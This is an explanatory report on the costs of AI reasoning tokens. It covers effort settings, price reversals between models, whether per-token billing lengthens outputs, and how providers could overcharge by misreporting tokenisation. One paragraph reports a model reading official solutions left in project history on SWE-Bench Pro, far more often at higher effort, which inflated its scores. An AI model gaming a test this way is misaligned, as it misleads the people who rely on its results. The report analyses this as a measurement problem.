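The clearest way to measure the benefit of reasoning is to compare the same model with and without it. Epoch AI's data include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, both without extended reasoning and with a large allowance for it.

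| Test | Tokens without reasoning | Tokens with reasoning | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 591 | 13,013 | 66% | 77% |
| MATH, hardest level | 823 | 13,667 | 68% | 91% |
| Mock AIME | 1,436 | 26,990 | 22% | 58% |

The output grew by a factor of 17 to 22, and the benefit depended heavily on the type of question. Wani and colleagues proposed a formula for comparing such cases, which they call the Token Economy Score:

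*Score* = (gain in accuracy, in percentage points) ÷ (tokens with reasoning ÷ tokens without)

By this formula, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 0.5 on GPQA Diamond, 1.4 on MATH and 1.9 on Mock AIME. Wani and colleagues treat anything above 1 as efficient, but acknowledge that this threshold is a convention. A percentage point of accuracy may be worth far more to a hospital than to a company writing advertisements.

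Their own results follow the same pattern. Reasoning helps most when each step depends on the one before, as in contest maths or programming. It helps least on questions that mainly test knowledge, because a model that never learned a fact is unlikely to recover it by thinking for longer. How difficult people find a question is a poorer guide to how much reasoning will help.

Returns also shrink as effort rises. The next table covers steps from a medium or high effort setting to a higher one. Its figures for token growth are derived from the scores that Wani and colleagues report.

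| Model and test | Change in effort | Tokens multiplied by about | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPQA Diamond | High to extra-high | 1.7 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | High to extra-high | 1.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5.2, MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | Medium to extra-high | 6 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2, AIME 2025 (contest maths) | Medium to extra-high | 2.3 | +2.3 |
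| GPT-5.2, LiveCodeBench (programming) | Medium to extra-high | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPQA Diamond | High to maximum | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | High to maximum | 1.6 | +2.4 |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two losses may come from overthinking, in which a model finds the right answer but keeps reasoning and changes it. The differences are too small to establish this. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a drop of 1.7 points is about three questions. AIME 2025 has only 30, and the gain there is less than one question. The increase in tokens is much more certain than any gain or loss in accuracy.

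A small gain in accuracy can still be worth paying for. On OckBench, GPT-5.5 solved 86% of the problems at medium effort for $28.20 and 90% at extra-high effort for $79.60. The eight additional problems cost about $6.40 each, compared with an average of 16 cents for the first 172. That would be too much to pay for help with homework, but well worth it to fix a bug that is keeping a company's website offline.

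### Extra tokens at equal accuracy

Extra tokens are wasted only if fewer would have produced an equally good result on the same task. In OckBench's most striking comparison of models with nearly equal accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at medium effort solved 82.0% of the problems with an average of 3,177 tokens, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash at maximum effort solved 82.5% with an average of 83,585, about 26 times as many.

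The gap on everyday work is probably smaller, because Du and colleagues deliberately selected problems on which models differ widely in length. DeepSeek's tokens are also so cheap that its entire run cost $4.70, about half of GPT-5.4's $9.50. The comparison does not show that the DeepSeek model could have managed with fewer tokens, since a weaker model may need more steps than a stronger one to solve the same problem.

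Heavy token use on simple questions is better evidence of waste, because even a weak model should need few tokens to recall a fact. In *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models*, Nous Research found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

Comparing a model with a version of itself trained to write less avoids the differences in ability that complicate comparisons between models. Du and colleagues retrained a small DeepSeek model with a length penalty that varied with the difficulty of the problem. On OckBench's maths problems, its average output fell from 41,415 tokens to 23,671, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 14.5% to 15.5%. At least 43% of its original output was therefore unnecessary. However, the model is far weaker than those businesses pay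 for, and the best commercial models may produce less unnecessary output.

Sun, Kwon and colleagues applied a similar test to eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They changed only the effort setting and looked at the tasks a model solved at every level. In the most extreme case, the highest level cost 42 times as much as the lowest. More typically, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, going from low to extra-high effort multiplied the cost of tasks by 2.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and by 3.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.

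On these tasks, the extra spending did not increase success. But buyers only learn which tasks were easy after trying them, and may sensibly pay for high effort as insurance. To see how much of the spending was avoidable, Sun, Kwon and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and repeated it at the highest only if the first attempt failed a check. For every model and test, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort. After including the cost of failed first attempts, the median saving was 41.5% on GPQA Diamond, 25.3% on contest maths and 15.5% on software tasks. The method requires a reliable way to check the work, which many businesses lack. It also gives the model two chances at a hard task, which probably accounts for some of its success.

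Turning reasoning off does not always save money. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off. Brief reasoning before each step apparently helped it avoid many wrong steps.

More effort can also raise a model's score by leading it to look up the answers. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, a test based on real software projects, a project's history sometimes contains the official solution. GPT-5.6 Sol looked at the solution in 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra-high effort. When researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. The original scores therefore overstate the benefit of extra reasoning.

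*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for visible answers. It introduces YapBench, a set of questions that each have a short, complete answer. For each question, the researchers identified the shortest response that people still judged correct, clear and sufficient, and measured how much longer each model's answer was. Hidden reasoning has no such baseline, because nobody knows how little reasoning a given model needs to reach the answer.

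### Paying for failure

Under per-token billing, customers pay for wrong answers as well as right ones, and wrong answers are often long. Du and colleagues tested OpenAI's models at nine reasoning settings and found that the models generally used more tokens on harder problems. On problems the models almost never solved, usage varied widely but was often still high, and the models did not stop early when they were making no progress.

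A small model can cost more per correct answer than a large one if it uses more tokens and fails more often. Qwen3.5-9B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 116,200 tokens per OckBench problem and solved 21.5% of the problems, which works out to about 540,000 tokens per correct answer. A much larger model from the same family averaged 26,200 tokens and solved 67.5%, or about 39,000 tokens per correct answer. The larger model would still be cheaper per correct answer if its tokens cost ten times as much.

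Long failed attempts aren't evidence of padding, since a model cannot predict that it will fail. Stopping attempts early would also lose the occasional solution that comes only near the end.

### When cheaper tokens cost more

*The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often list prices mislead buyers. It compared the list prices of eight reasoning models with the cost of running them on the same tasks. The study defined a model's list price as the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens. Its first version, from March, used 11,872 questions from nine sets covering maths, science, programming, general knowledge and open-ended chat. The table shows four of the eight models.

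| Model | List price | Reasoning tokens | Cost of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | 208.7 million | $643 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | 91.9 million | $1,169 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | 34.1 million | $527 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | 24.2 million | $768 |

Gemini 3 Flash had by far the lowest list price of the four models, but it cost 22% more to run than GPT-5.2 because it used six times as many reasoning tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 cost about a third less to run than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although its list price was more than double.

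The eight models form 28 pairs, which gives 252 comparisons across nine sets of questions. In 55 of these, or 21.8%, the model with the lower list price cost more. Chen and colleagues revised the study in May 2026 to cover 12 tasks, including work by agents, and the share rose to 32%. In the revised study, Gemini 3 Flash cost 38% more than GPT-5.4, despite a list price 80% lower. The higher share doesn't mean that reversals became more common between March and May, because the researchers changed both the tasks and at least one of the models. It suggests that list prices are even less reliable for agents, which differ in how many steps they take as well as in how long they reason. On the same request, one model might take ten times as many turns as another.

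Reasoning was the main cause in the first version. When the researchers set the price of reasoning tokens to zero and recalculated the bills, the average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8. On one lottery maths problem, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both reached the correct answer by a similar method and wrote visible answers of about the same length, but GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 11,749. The answer cost about 1.4 cents from GPT-5.2 and 3.7 cents from Gemini 3 Flash, even though Gemini 3 Flash has cheaper tokens.

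The most extreme reversal in the paper is less informative because the researchers ran one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, without extended reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Haiku and 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which did reason.

These results measure cost and don't show whether the extra tokens were wasted. Yeabin Moon notes in *The Price of Thinking* (2026) that the study ran each model at a single reasoning setting and analysed cost separately from quality, so a model that cost more on a task may also have solved more of it. In a more recent reversal, Artificial Analysis calculated that Claude Sonnet 5 would cost more per task than Opus 4.8 once a promotional discount ended, even though Sonnet models have cheaper tokens than Opus models.

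### The same request, several times

Resending a request and comparing the bills may not reveal padding, because the number of reasoning tokens can vary widely between identical requests. Chen and colleagues ran 60 contest maths problems six times each on three models. The longest run of a problem used up to 2.0 times as many reasoning tokens as the shortest for Gemini 3 Flash, up to 2.9 times for GPT-5.2 and up to 9.7 times for GPT-5 Mini. These differences came mostly or entirely from the randomness with which models generate text, but the researchers spread the runs over several days, so a change on the provider's side could have contributed.

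The researchers also estimated the cost of a request from the five most similar earlier requests. The average error across all eight models was 3.1 cents, compared with 4.0 cents for guessing each model's average cost. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the estimates explained almost none of the variation in cost.

A long bill for a single request is therefore weak evidence of padding. An average over many requests is better evidence. Chen and colleagues found that the typical spread between runs of one request was 29% of its average length. If a business repeated the same thousand requests every month, and the random differences were independent, they would largely cancel out, leaving the average uncertain by about 1%. The business could then detect a 10% rise in average length, which it could not do from a single request.

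## Whether billing is what makes outputs longer

Token billing can reward long outputs, and models do write more than they did in 2023, but the revenue is not part of the signal that trains them. Models learn to reason at length through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem many times. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software makes high-scoring ones more likely in future. The score usually reflects whether the answer was right or whether a rater liked it. A model is rewarded for revenue only if someone includes revenue in the score, and there is no public evidence that any provider has done so.

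If billing does lengthen outputs, it must therefore work through the people who design the training, choose the settings and decide what to release.

### From revenue to the model

The easiest thing for these people to change is the default reasoning effort, which in effect sets the amount of reasoning for most customers, since few choose another level. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company lowered the default in Claude Code, its coding assistant, from high to medium in March 2026. The company added startup notices and a selector to remind people that they could switch back, but most stayed on medium.

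A provider can also change output length through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In April, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final responses to 100. It could just as easily have added a line asking for thorough explanations. The system prompt matters most in finished products such as chatbots and coding assistants, because developers who build on the bare model mostly write their own instructions.

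Some services choose which model answers each question. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router, software that switches to deeper reasoning when a question seems to need it (Fortune, 2025). Suppose a router sends 10% of questions to a reasoning model that uses 3,000 tokens, while the rest get a 300-token answer. The average is 570 tokens. If the company raises the reasoning model's share to 15%, the average rises 24% to 705 tokens, although neither model has changed. A service that bills by the token would have a financial reason to make this change, but OpenAI had no such reason with ChatGPT's subscribers, who pay a flat fee.

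Billing could also lengthen outputs less visibly, through training. Developers can deduct points for length, as Du and colleagues did with a small DeepSeek model. A company that omits this penalty, or sets it low, gets longer reasoning without explicitly rewarding length. Too strong a penalty makes the model give up early on hard problems, so finding the right one takes work, and revenue could influence how much of that work a company thinks is worth doing.

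Choosing which version of a model to release could also make outputs longer. Suppose two candidates perform equally well, but one writes 10% more than the other. If the company releases the wordier one because it earns more, and does so five times in a row, output grows by 61% even though no training run rewarded length. There is no public evidence that any company chooses this way.

Neglect is the route that requires the least intent, because answers can stay needlessly long without anyone at the company wanting them to, if nobody is assigned to shorten them. A provider pays for its own inefficient hardware, so it assigns engineers to improve it, but metered customers pay for needless tokens, so removing them is less urgent. Du and colleagues argue that providers who bill by the token "inadvertently" penalise efficient reasoning. Neglect would also be the hardest route to prove, since it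 leaves no decision to cite as evidence.

Token use can also rise by accident. In late March 2026, Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to make resuming an old session cheaper. A bug caused the software to discard earlier reasoning on every turn, which also stopped it from using cached input. Anthropic believes this is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The company took over a week to find the cause. To customers watching their usage, the bug would have looked much like padding.

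### Causes that do not depend on the bill

Other causes of longer outputs are better documented than billing. Human raters and the models that developers use as automated raters tend to prefer longer answers, so training on their judgements lengthens answers. Du and colleagues note that preference-based rankings have the same bias and encourage developers to inflate token counts. Reinforcement learning also lengthens hidden reasoning. On hard problems, attempts that include a second try or a check are more often right, so training makes them more common, along with any repetition they happen to contain.

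Companies also compete on benchmark scores. A higher score brings publicity, and the number of tokens used to achieve it has often gone unreported. That has begun to change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) started reporting the average cost and time per task for every model on its index, along with the number of tokens.

All these pressures would act on a model even if its maker gave it away.

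### Models that anyone can run

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that define a model, which allows a rough test. Other companies can then run these models and sell the output, and the maker normally earns nothing from those tokens. If token revenue were the main cause of length, open-weight models should produce shorter outputs than closed ones. The test is rough because many makers of open-weight models also sell tokens themselves. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, offers Kimi K2.6 through its own service, and at least four other companies sell access to it, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026).

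In August 2025, the evidence pointed clearly against billing as the cause of longer outputs. The open-weight models that Nous Research tested used more tokens than the closed ones. The gap was largest on five trivial questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, and less than twofold on maths problems and logic puzzles. Closed models' outputs had become shorter from version to version, while those of DeepSeek and Qwen models had become longer. Nous Research suggested that the makers of open models were optimising for benchmark results rather than efficiency in everyday use.

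The study used only six maths problems and had to rely on billed tokens. Relying on billed tokens strengthens the result, though, because if closed providers had inflated their counts, the true gap would have been even larger.

The model in the study that used the fewest tokens on trivial questions, OpenAI's newly released gpt-oss-120b, was itself open-weight. On one problem about apple trees, it averaged 268 reasoning tokens, compared with 3,104 for DeepSeek-R1-0528. It wrote in clipped phrases and rarely checked a result twice. Nous Research thinks the model inherited this style from OpenAI's commercial models. In this case, length seems to depend on how a laboratory trains its models, whether or not it then sells the tokens.

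More recent comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) gave nine model configurations 113 maths problems, most of them unsolved. The models solved very few. Failed attempts are usually longer than successful ones, so a weak model may look wordy only because it fails more often. Comparing only the failed attempts avoids this problem.

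| Model | Weights | Average tokens per failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 82,400 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 63,000 |
| GLM 5.1 | Open | 62,100 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 59,200 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Closed | 40,300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | Closed | 39,900 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 23,100 |

Three of the four closed models wrote less than any of the open ones, but the fourth, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the most of all, more than three times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anthropic and Google both charge by the token, so billing alone cannot explain that difference. The open models ran with a limit of 128,000 tokens, which may have cut some of their attempts short. The output of open models is also no longer growing steadily. Kimi K3 averaged 48,400 tokens across all the problems, compared with 58,900 for Kimi K2.6.

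Artificial Analysis found a similar mixture in April 2026. Kimi K2.6 used about 160 million reasoning tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's index, more than GPT-5.4 (110 million) but fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (190 million), both of which are closed models.

The size of the gap also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. Du and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed 5.1 times as many tokens as GPT-5.2 for similar accuracy. That figure matches their results on maths problems for GPT-5.2 at low effort, which solved 41.5% with an average of 5,003 tokens, while DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 43.5% with 25,492. But DeepSeek-V3.2 used about as many tokens as OpenAI's older o4-mini at high effort, which also solved 43.5% and used 25,677, and fewer than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved 41% with 30,622.

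Differences in ability probably account for much of the variation. *Decomposing Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes most of the efficiency gaps among 25 models to how robust their logic was, although the overhead from wordiness also varied ninefold.

These comparisons show that reasoning can become very long when the model's maker earns little from the tokens. Revenue could still add some length to the outputs of closed models. Their makers usually run them on their own busy hardware, which gives them a reason to shorten outputs, and this could hide any lengthening caused by billing.

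### Fewer tokens at a higher price

Several companies that charge by the token have deliberately reduced token use. Willison noted that Google's September 2025 previews of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite used 24% and 50% fewer output tokens than their predecessors on Artificial Analysis's index. That November, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro also used fewer tokens than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

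OpenAI has made brevity a selling point. In its September 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Astra*, it told business customers that it had trained the model to complete tasks with fewer tokens and retries, which would lower their cost per task. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when both ran at maximum effort. On the general index, Astra matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 while using 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000.

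This is hard to reconcile with a policy of padding. At Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens, its 27,000 tokens cost the customer $1.35, and Fable's 78,000 would have cost $3.90. OpenAI could have matched Fable's length and charged about $5.80 for the whole task instead of $3.26, still well below the $7.63 the task cost with Fable. It gave up that revenue, presumably because lower bills and faster answers win customers, and because shorter outputs let the same hardware serve more customers.

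But OpenAI also raised the price. Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as Sol's, and Artificial Analysis found that the average index task at maximum effort cost about 60% more than before. Coding tasks cost about 15% more. Results also improved, by 6 points on the general index and 7 on the coding index. Gemini 3 Pro similarly used fewer tokens than its predecessor but was among the most expensive models to run on the index.

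A falling token count is therefore weak evidence that a company has put lower bills for its customers ahead of its own revenue. As the game between providers suggested, a company with a strong product can earn more by raising its price than by lengthening its answers. These cases do count against the idea that per-token billing makes ever longer outputs inevitable, since at least one provider has chosen to sell fewer tokens at a higher price per token.

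### When providers asked for less

The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 are the best-documented case of a provider trying to shorten its output. Anthropic lowered the default effort on 4 March because Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at high effort that the program appeared frozen, and because users at that setting consumed a lot of tokens. In the company's tests, medium effort was only slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. It also let subscribers do more before reaching their usage limits.

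Customers soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic restored the higher default on 7 April. The line about 25 and 100 words was in place only from 16 to 20 April. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but broader tests run after the complaints showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company immediately removed the line.

The company restored the higher default even though many Claude Code users pay a flat fee, which suggests that fear of losing customers over quality can outweigh the cost of tokens. A sceptic could reply that the episode ended with more reasoning than it began with. The default for Opus 4.7, then the newest model, became extra-high, one step above the old setting. Customers who pay by the token get that default too.

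The account also has limits as evidence. Anthropic wrote it to answer complaints that Claude had become worse, so the company had a strong reason to explain why its cuts had seemed sensible. It had no reason to discuss padding, because its critics were not accusing it of that.

Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7 is more verbose than Opus 4.6 and produces more output tokens, which it says makes the model smarter on hard problems. It used training, prompting and product changes to reduce the verbosity. On OckBench, however, Opus 4.7 used only about a quarter as many tokens as its predecessor. Perhaps the model reasons more briefly about self-contained problems but writes more over long coding sessions. Claims that a model's output has become longer or shorter are hard to interpret without knowing the task and the effort setting.

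The episode also shows that providers hear much more about models reasoning too little than about models reasoning too much. Customers notice within weeks when too little reasoning makes a model's work worse, but if a model reasons too much and still gets the right answer, the only signs are a slower response and a larger bill. A company that simply responds to complaints will therefore gradually make its models reason for longer, however it charges.

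ChatGPT is a case where the shorter setting lasted. On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending harder questions to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* presented the change as a saving. The Decoder stressed that most users do not want to wait minutes for an answer, and noted that OpenAI had already added an "Answer now" button to cut the reasoning short. Both explanations are plausible, and the change itself doesn't favour either.

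If the saving was the reason, this is a clear example of payment affecting the amount of reasoning, because OpenAI bears the whole cost of a free user's tokens. There is no equally well-documented case of a provider doing the opposite and lengthening reasoning because its customers paid for each token. But the record is probably lopsided, because companies like to announce that they have saved their customers money, and a company that had padded its answers would be unlikely to admit it.

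### Motives

Critics of the providers argue that the opacity of token bills is not accidental. They say customers who could see what hidden reasoning, added instructions and re-sent conversation each cost them would demand cheaper ways of handling long tasks, so a provider has no financial reason to show these costs. The argument does not depend on a conspiracy, since companies design their products to show what a model can do and keep their invoices simple, which benefits the seller.

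The companies say they cut tokens to speed up responses, lower bills and make usage limits last longer. These reasons are credible because shorter outputs also help a company that has busy hardware, flat-fee subscribers or cheaper rivals.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Critics mainly object to how little providers disclose, and a company can hide its reasoning text while working hard to shorten it. But hiding the text also removes one source of pressure to do so. A customer who could read 3,000 tokens of reasoning and see the answer appear after the first 500 could complain about the other 2,500. Without the text, that customer sees only a token count, and the provider has less reason to look for waste. Token-based billing makes the waste even easier to neglect, because the customer pays for it.

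Present evidence suggests that training methods and competition for quality explain most of the length, since they are enough to produce long outputs even in models that earn their makers little. The most plausible effect of billing is to make providers slower to remove unnecessary length. Deliberate padding by a major provider remains possible, but none of these comparisons or company accounts documents it.

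### Separating billing from its rivals

A change in billing with the model held fixed would provide much better evidence. GitHub's switch to metered billing for Copilot in June 2026 could provide it, but a researcher would need results from the same requests, sent to the same version of the model at the same effort level before and after the switch. Ordinary usage figures would not be enough, because customers also change what they ask for when they start paying by the token.

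Other things may change in the same month, so the test also needs a similar product that kept its flat fee. Let *A*₀ and *A*₁ be the average number of tokens per request before and after the switch in the product that changed its billing, and *B*₀ and *B*₁ the averages in the product that did not. The estimated effect of billing is then

*Effect* = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) − (*B*₁ − *B*₀)

If the first product's average went from 2,000 to 2,300 tokens and the second's from 2,000 to 2,100, the estimate would be 200 tokens, or 10%. With a thousand requests, each average is again uncertain by about 1%. The estimate combines four averages, so it is uncertain by about 2%, and an effect of 10% would be easy to detect.

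A quicker test is possible if a company sells the same product through both flat-fee and metered accounts. A researcher could send identical requests through each in the same week and compare the token counts. A consistent difference would be hard to attribute to training, because both accounts would use the same model.

Holding the model fixed, however, limits the test to what a provider can change after training, such as defaults, system prompts and routing. If revenue affects the length penalty or the choice of which version to release, both accounts would receive the same overlong model and the test would find no difference. Detecting that would take internal records showing whether staff looked at revenue per request when they set the penalty or chose between candidate versions.

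## Billing one text as more tokens, and the case for charging by the character

If a buyer cannot see how the model split an answer into tokens, the provider can charge more for the same text by reporting a finer split than the real one. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which city is the oldest in the world. The model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider reports four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", which doubles the charge for the output.

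### What a false split earns

Artola Velasco and colleagues describe the provider's profit on an answer as

*U* = *R* − *G* − *F*

Here *R* is the revenue from the tokens the provider reports, *G* is the cost of generating the actual tokens, and *F* is the cost of preparing a false report. A false split raises *R* but leaves *G* unchanged, because the text has already been generated. The buyer's benefit also stays the same, since it depends only on the text. Splitting tokens at random doesn't require running the model again, so *F* is close to zero and almost all the extra revenue is profit.

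English text averages about four characters per token, so a provider that reported every character as a separate token could roughly quadruple the charge for an answer. A smaller exaggeration would be harder to notice and could help a provider undercut its rivals. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens and its model uses 2,000 tokens for a task, for a bill of 2 cents. A dishonest competitor running the same model could advertise $8 per million, report 2,500 tokens and collect the same 2 cents. Customers who compare list prices would choose the dishonest provider.

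A provider that did this would break its contract and risk its reputation, and the paper documents no case of it. Artola Velasco and colleagues reply that companies in other industries, such as the carmakers that falsified emissions data, have cheated despite similar risks, and that a growing number of small AI providers have less reputation to lose. But many small providers run open-weight models, whose tokenisers anyone can download, so their customers can more easily check the count.

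### Honest bills for the same text can differ

One way to check a bill is to run the model's tokeniser over the answer and compare the token counts. The tokeniser always splits a given text in the same way, which researchers call the canonical tokenisation. Models learn from text split this way, but when they write, they occasionally build a word from different tokens. A provider that reports its token count honestly can therefore bill for a different number from the canonical one.

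In *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (2025), Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues measured how often models give identical answers with different token counts. They asked several models to translate, correct or rephrase short texts from Wikipedia, repeating each request 100 times. In one case, a Qwen model translated a sentence about a Brazilian river into German using 26 tokens on one run and 28 on another. The two translations were identical, but the second would have cost 7.7% more.

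When the same German answer had more than one token count, the highest count could cost up to 15% more than the lowest. The researchers found such answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight models. They found none from Google's Gemini model, although a few of its outputs were not tokenized canonically. The problem was more common in languages with less training text. For Turkish and Swahili, at least 7% of the requests to one GPT-5 model produced identical answers at different prices.

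These differences don't necessarily cancel out in a long text. When an OpenAI model split a German word in an unusual way, it used the same split for every later occurrence in 88% of cases.

The token count for the same text can vary even when the provider is honest, which makes small amounts of cheating hard to prove. A buyer whose bill is two tokens above the canonical count cannot tell whether the model produced an unusual split or the provider invented one. An average excess of 10% across thousands of English answers would be much harder to explain as honest variation.

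### Keeping a false report plausible

Buyers would have a stronger check if providers had to disclose the probability the model assigned to each token. Many services use top-*p* sampling, which excludes unlikely tokens at every step. With *p* set at 0.95, the software chooses only from the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If a reported token falls outside that group, the model cannot have generated it, and the buyer can dispute the bill. A provider trying to overcharge without being caught would therefore look for the longest tokenisation in which every token passes this test.

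Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that this search is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time. Their proof builds on the Hamiltonian path problem, the problem of deciding whether a route along one-way streets can visit every place on a map exactly once.

For a map of three places, suppose the model wrote "aaaaaa" as a single token. The shorter tokens "a", "aa" and "aaa" each stand for one of the places. The proof sets the model's probabilities so that one of these tokens can plausibly follow another only if a street leads from the earlier token's place to the later one's, and so that no token can appear twice. Making six letters without a repeat takes all three tokens, since 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. A plausible tokenisation longer than a single token exists only if there is a route that visits each place exactly once. The same construction works for a map of any size,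 so a program that could always find the longest plausible tokenisation quickly could also solve every route problem quickly.

This result gives buyers little protection, because a dishonest provider can profit from any longer tokenisation, even if it can't find the longest plausible one. The theorem also covers the hardest cases, including artificial ones like the row of letters, and ordinary text may be much easier.

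To test this, the researchers wrote a simple program that makes a limited number of changes to the real tokenisation and checks once whether the result is plausible. If it isn't, the provider reports the real tokenisation. They tried the program on answers to 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 1.3. This makes unlikely tokens more common than at a temperature of 1, where the software uses the model's own probabilities. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the overcharge depended on how strictly the service excluded unlikely tokens.

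| Top-*p* setting | Largest overcharge |
|---|---|
| 0.99 (loosest) | 11.2% |
| 0.95 | 1.8% |
| 0.90 (strictest) | 0.28% |

Making more changes doesn't always bring in more money, because each makes the whole report less likely to pass the check. The figures in the table are for the most profitable number of changes at each setting. The program succeeded at temperatures above 1, which people tend to use for creative writing, so the risk is probably smaller for ordinary business requests.

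Checking whether a false report is plausible requires running the model once over the altered text. For the small Llama model, this used about as much energy as generating six tokens, whatever the length of the answer. At the loosest setting, a provider would earn the price of about 28 extra tokens on a 250-token answer, far more than the check would cost. At the strictest setting, it would earn less than the price of one extra token on average, so cheating would be profitable only if the price of a token were at least eight times the cost of the energy used to generate it.

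The overcharge applies only to text the buyer can see, which is a small part of many bills. In the 13.68-cent request described earlier, the visible answer cost 1.2 cents. Overstating its token count by 11.2% would add about 0.13 cents, or 1% of the total. The overcharge would be a much larger share of the bill for models without hidden reasoning.

Leading providers also disclose too little for buyers to run the plausibility check. When Chatzi and colleagues ran their tests, the GPT-5, Gemini and Claude services returned the text and the token count but not the tokens themselves. Buyers may also be unable to tighten the sampling. Anthropic, for example, rejects requests that change the temperature or top-*p* setting on Claude Sonnet 5.

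### Why the price has to depend on characters

Buyers and providers could agree on a pricing rule that gives providers nothing to gain by misreporting, instead of trying to catch false reports. Economists call such a rule incentive-compatible. Artola Velasco and colleagues work out which prices qualify.

If two tokenisations of the same text had different prices, a provider whose model generated the cheaper one could report the more expensive one at no cost and keep the difference. An incentive-compatible pricing rule must therefore base the price only on the text, regardless of how it is tokenised.

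The paper also assumes that the price is additive, so that the charge for an answer is the sum of the charges for its tokens. Model vocabularies normally include every single character as a token, so any text can be written one character at a time. Since all tokenisations of a text must cost the same, its price must equal the price of this version, which is the sum of the prices of its characters:

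*Price* = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + …

Each *n* is the number of times a character appears, and each *p* is that character's price. If all characters cost the same, the only possible rule is a fixed price per character. A user then pays for the eight characters in "Damascus", whether the provider reports two tokens or four. A fixed price per token fails the test whenever the vocabulary contains a token longer than one character, as every practical vocabulary does.

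The argument rules out per-token prices, but it leads to per-character prices only under the assumption that prices are additive. A fixed fee for each answer would also remove any reason to misreport how the text was split into tokens.

Charging by the character has a precedent in Google Cloud, which billed its PaLM 2 models per 1,000 characters of input and output, not counting spaces. In Google's example, five requests, each with 200 characters of input and 400 of output, cost $0.00125 at rates of $0.00025 per 1,000 input characters and $0.0005 per 1,000 output characters. A customer could check such a bill with a word processor. Google gave up character pricing after using it for several models. According to Firebase, its platform for app developers, token counts did not affect the price of older Gemini models on Google's cloud but did affect the price of Gemini 2.0.

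### Margins and languages

A provider's costs depend on tokens, so a price per character makes its profit margin vary from one answer to the next. To keep the same average margin, the provider can multiply its old price per token by the average number of tokens per character. Suppose it charged $40 per million tokens, spent $24 to generate them, and sold text that averaged four characters per token. The new price would be $10 per million characters. The table shows the effect on 300-token answers, each of which used to cost the buyer 1.2 cents.

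| Characters per token | Characters in answer | New charge | Provider's cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,500 | 1.50¢ | 0.72¢ | 52% |
| 4 | 1,200 | 1.20¢ | 0.72¢ | 40% |
| 3 | 900 | 0.90¢ | 0.72¢ | 20% |
| 2 | 600 | 0.60¢ | 0.72¢ | −20% |

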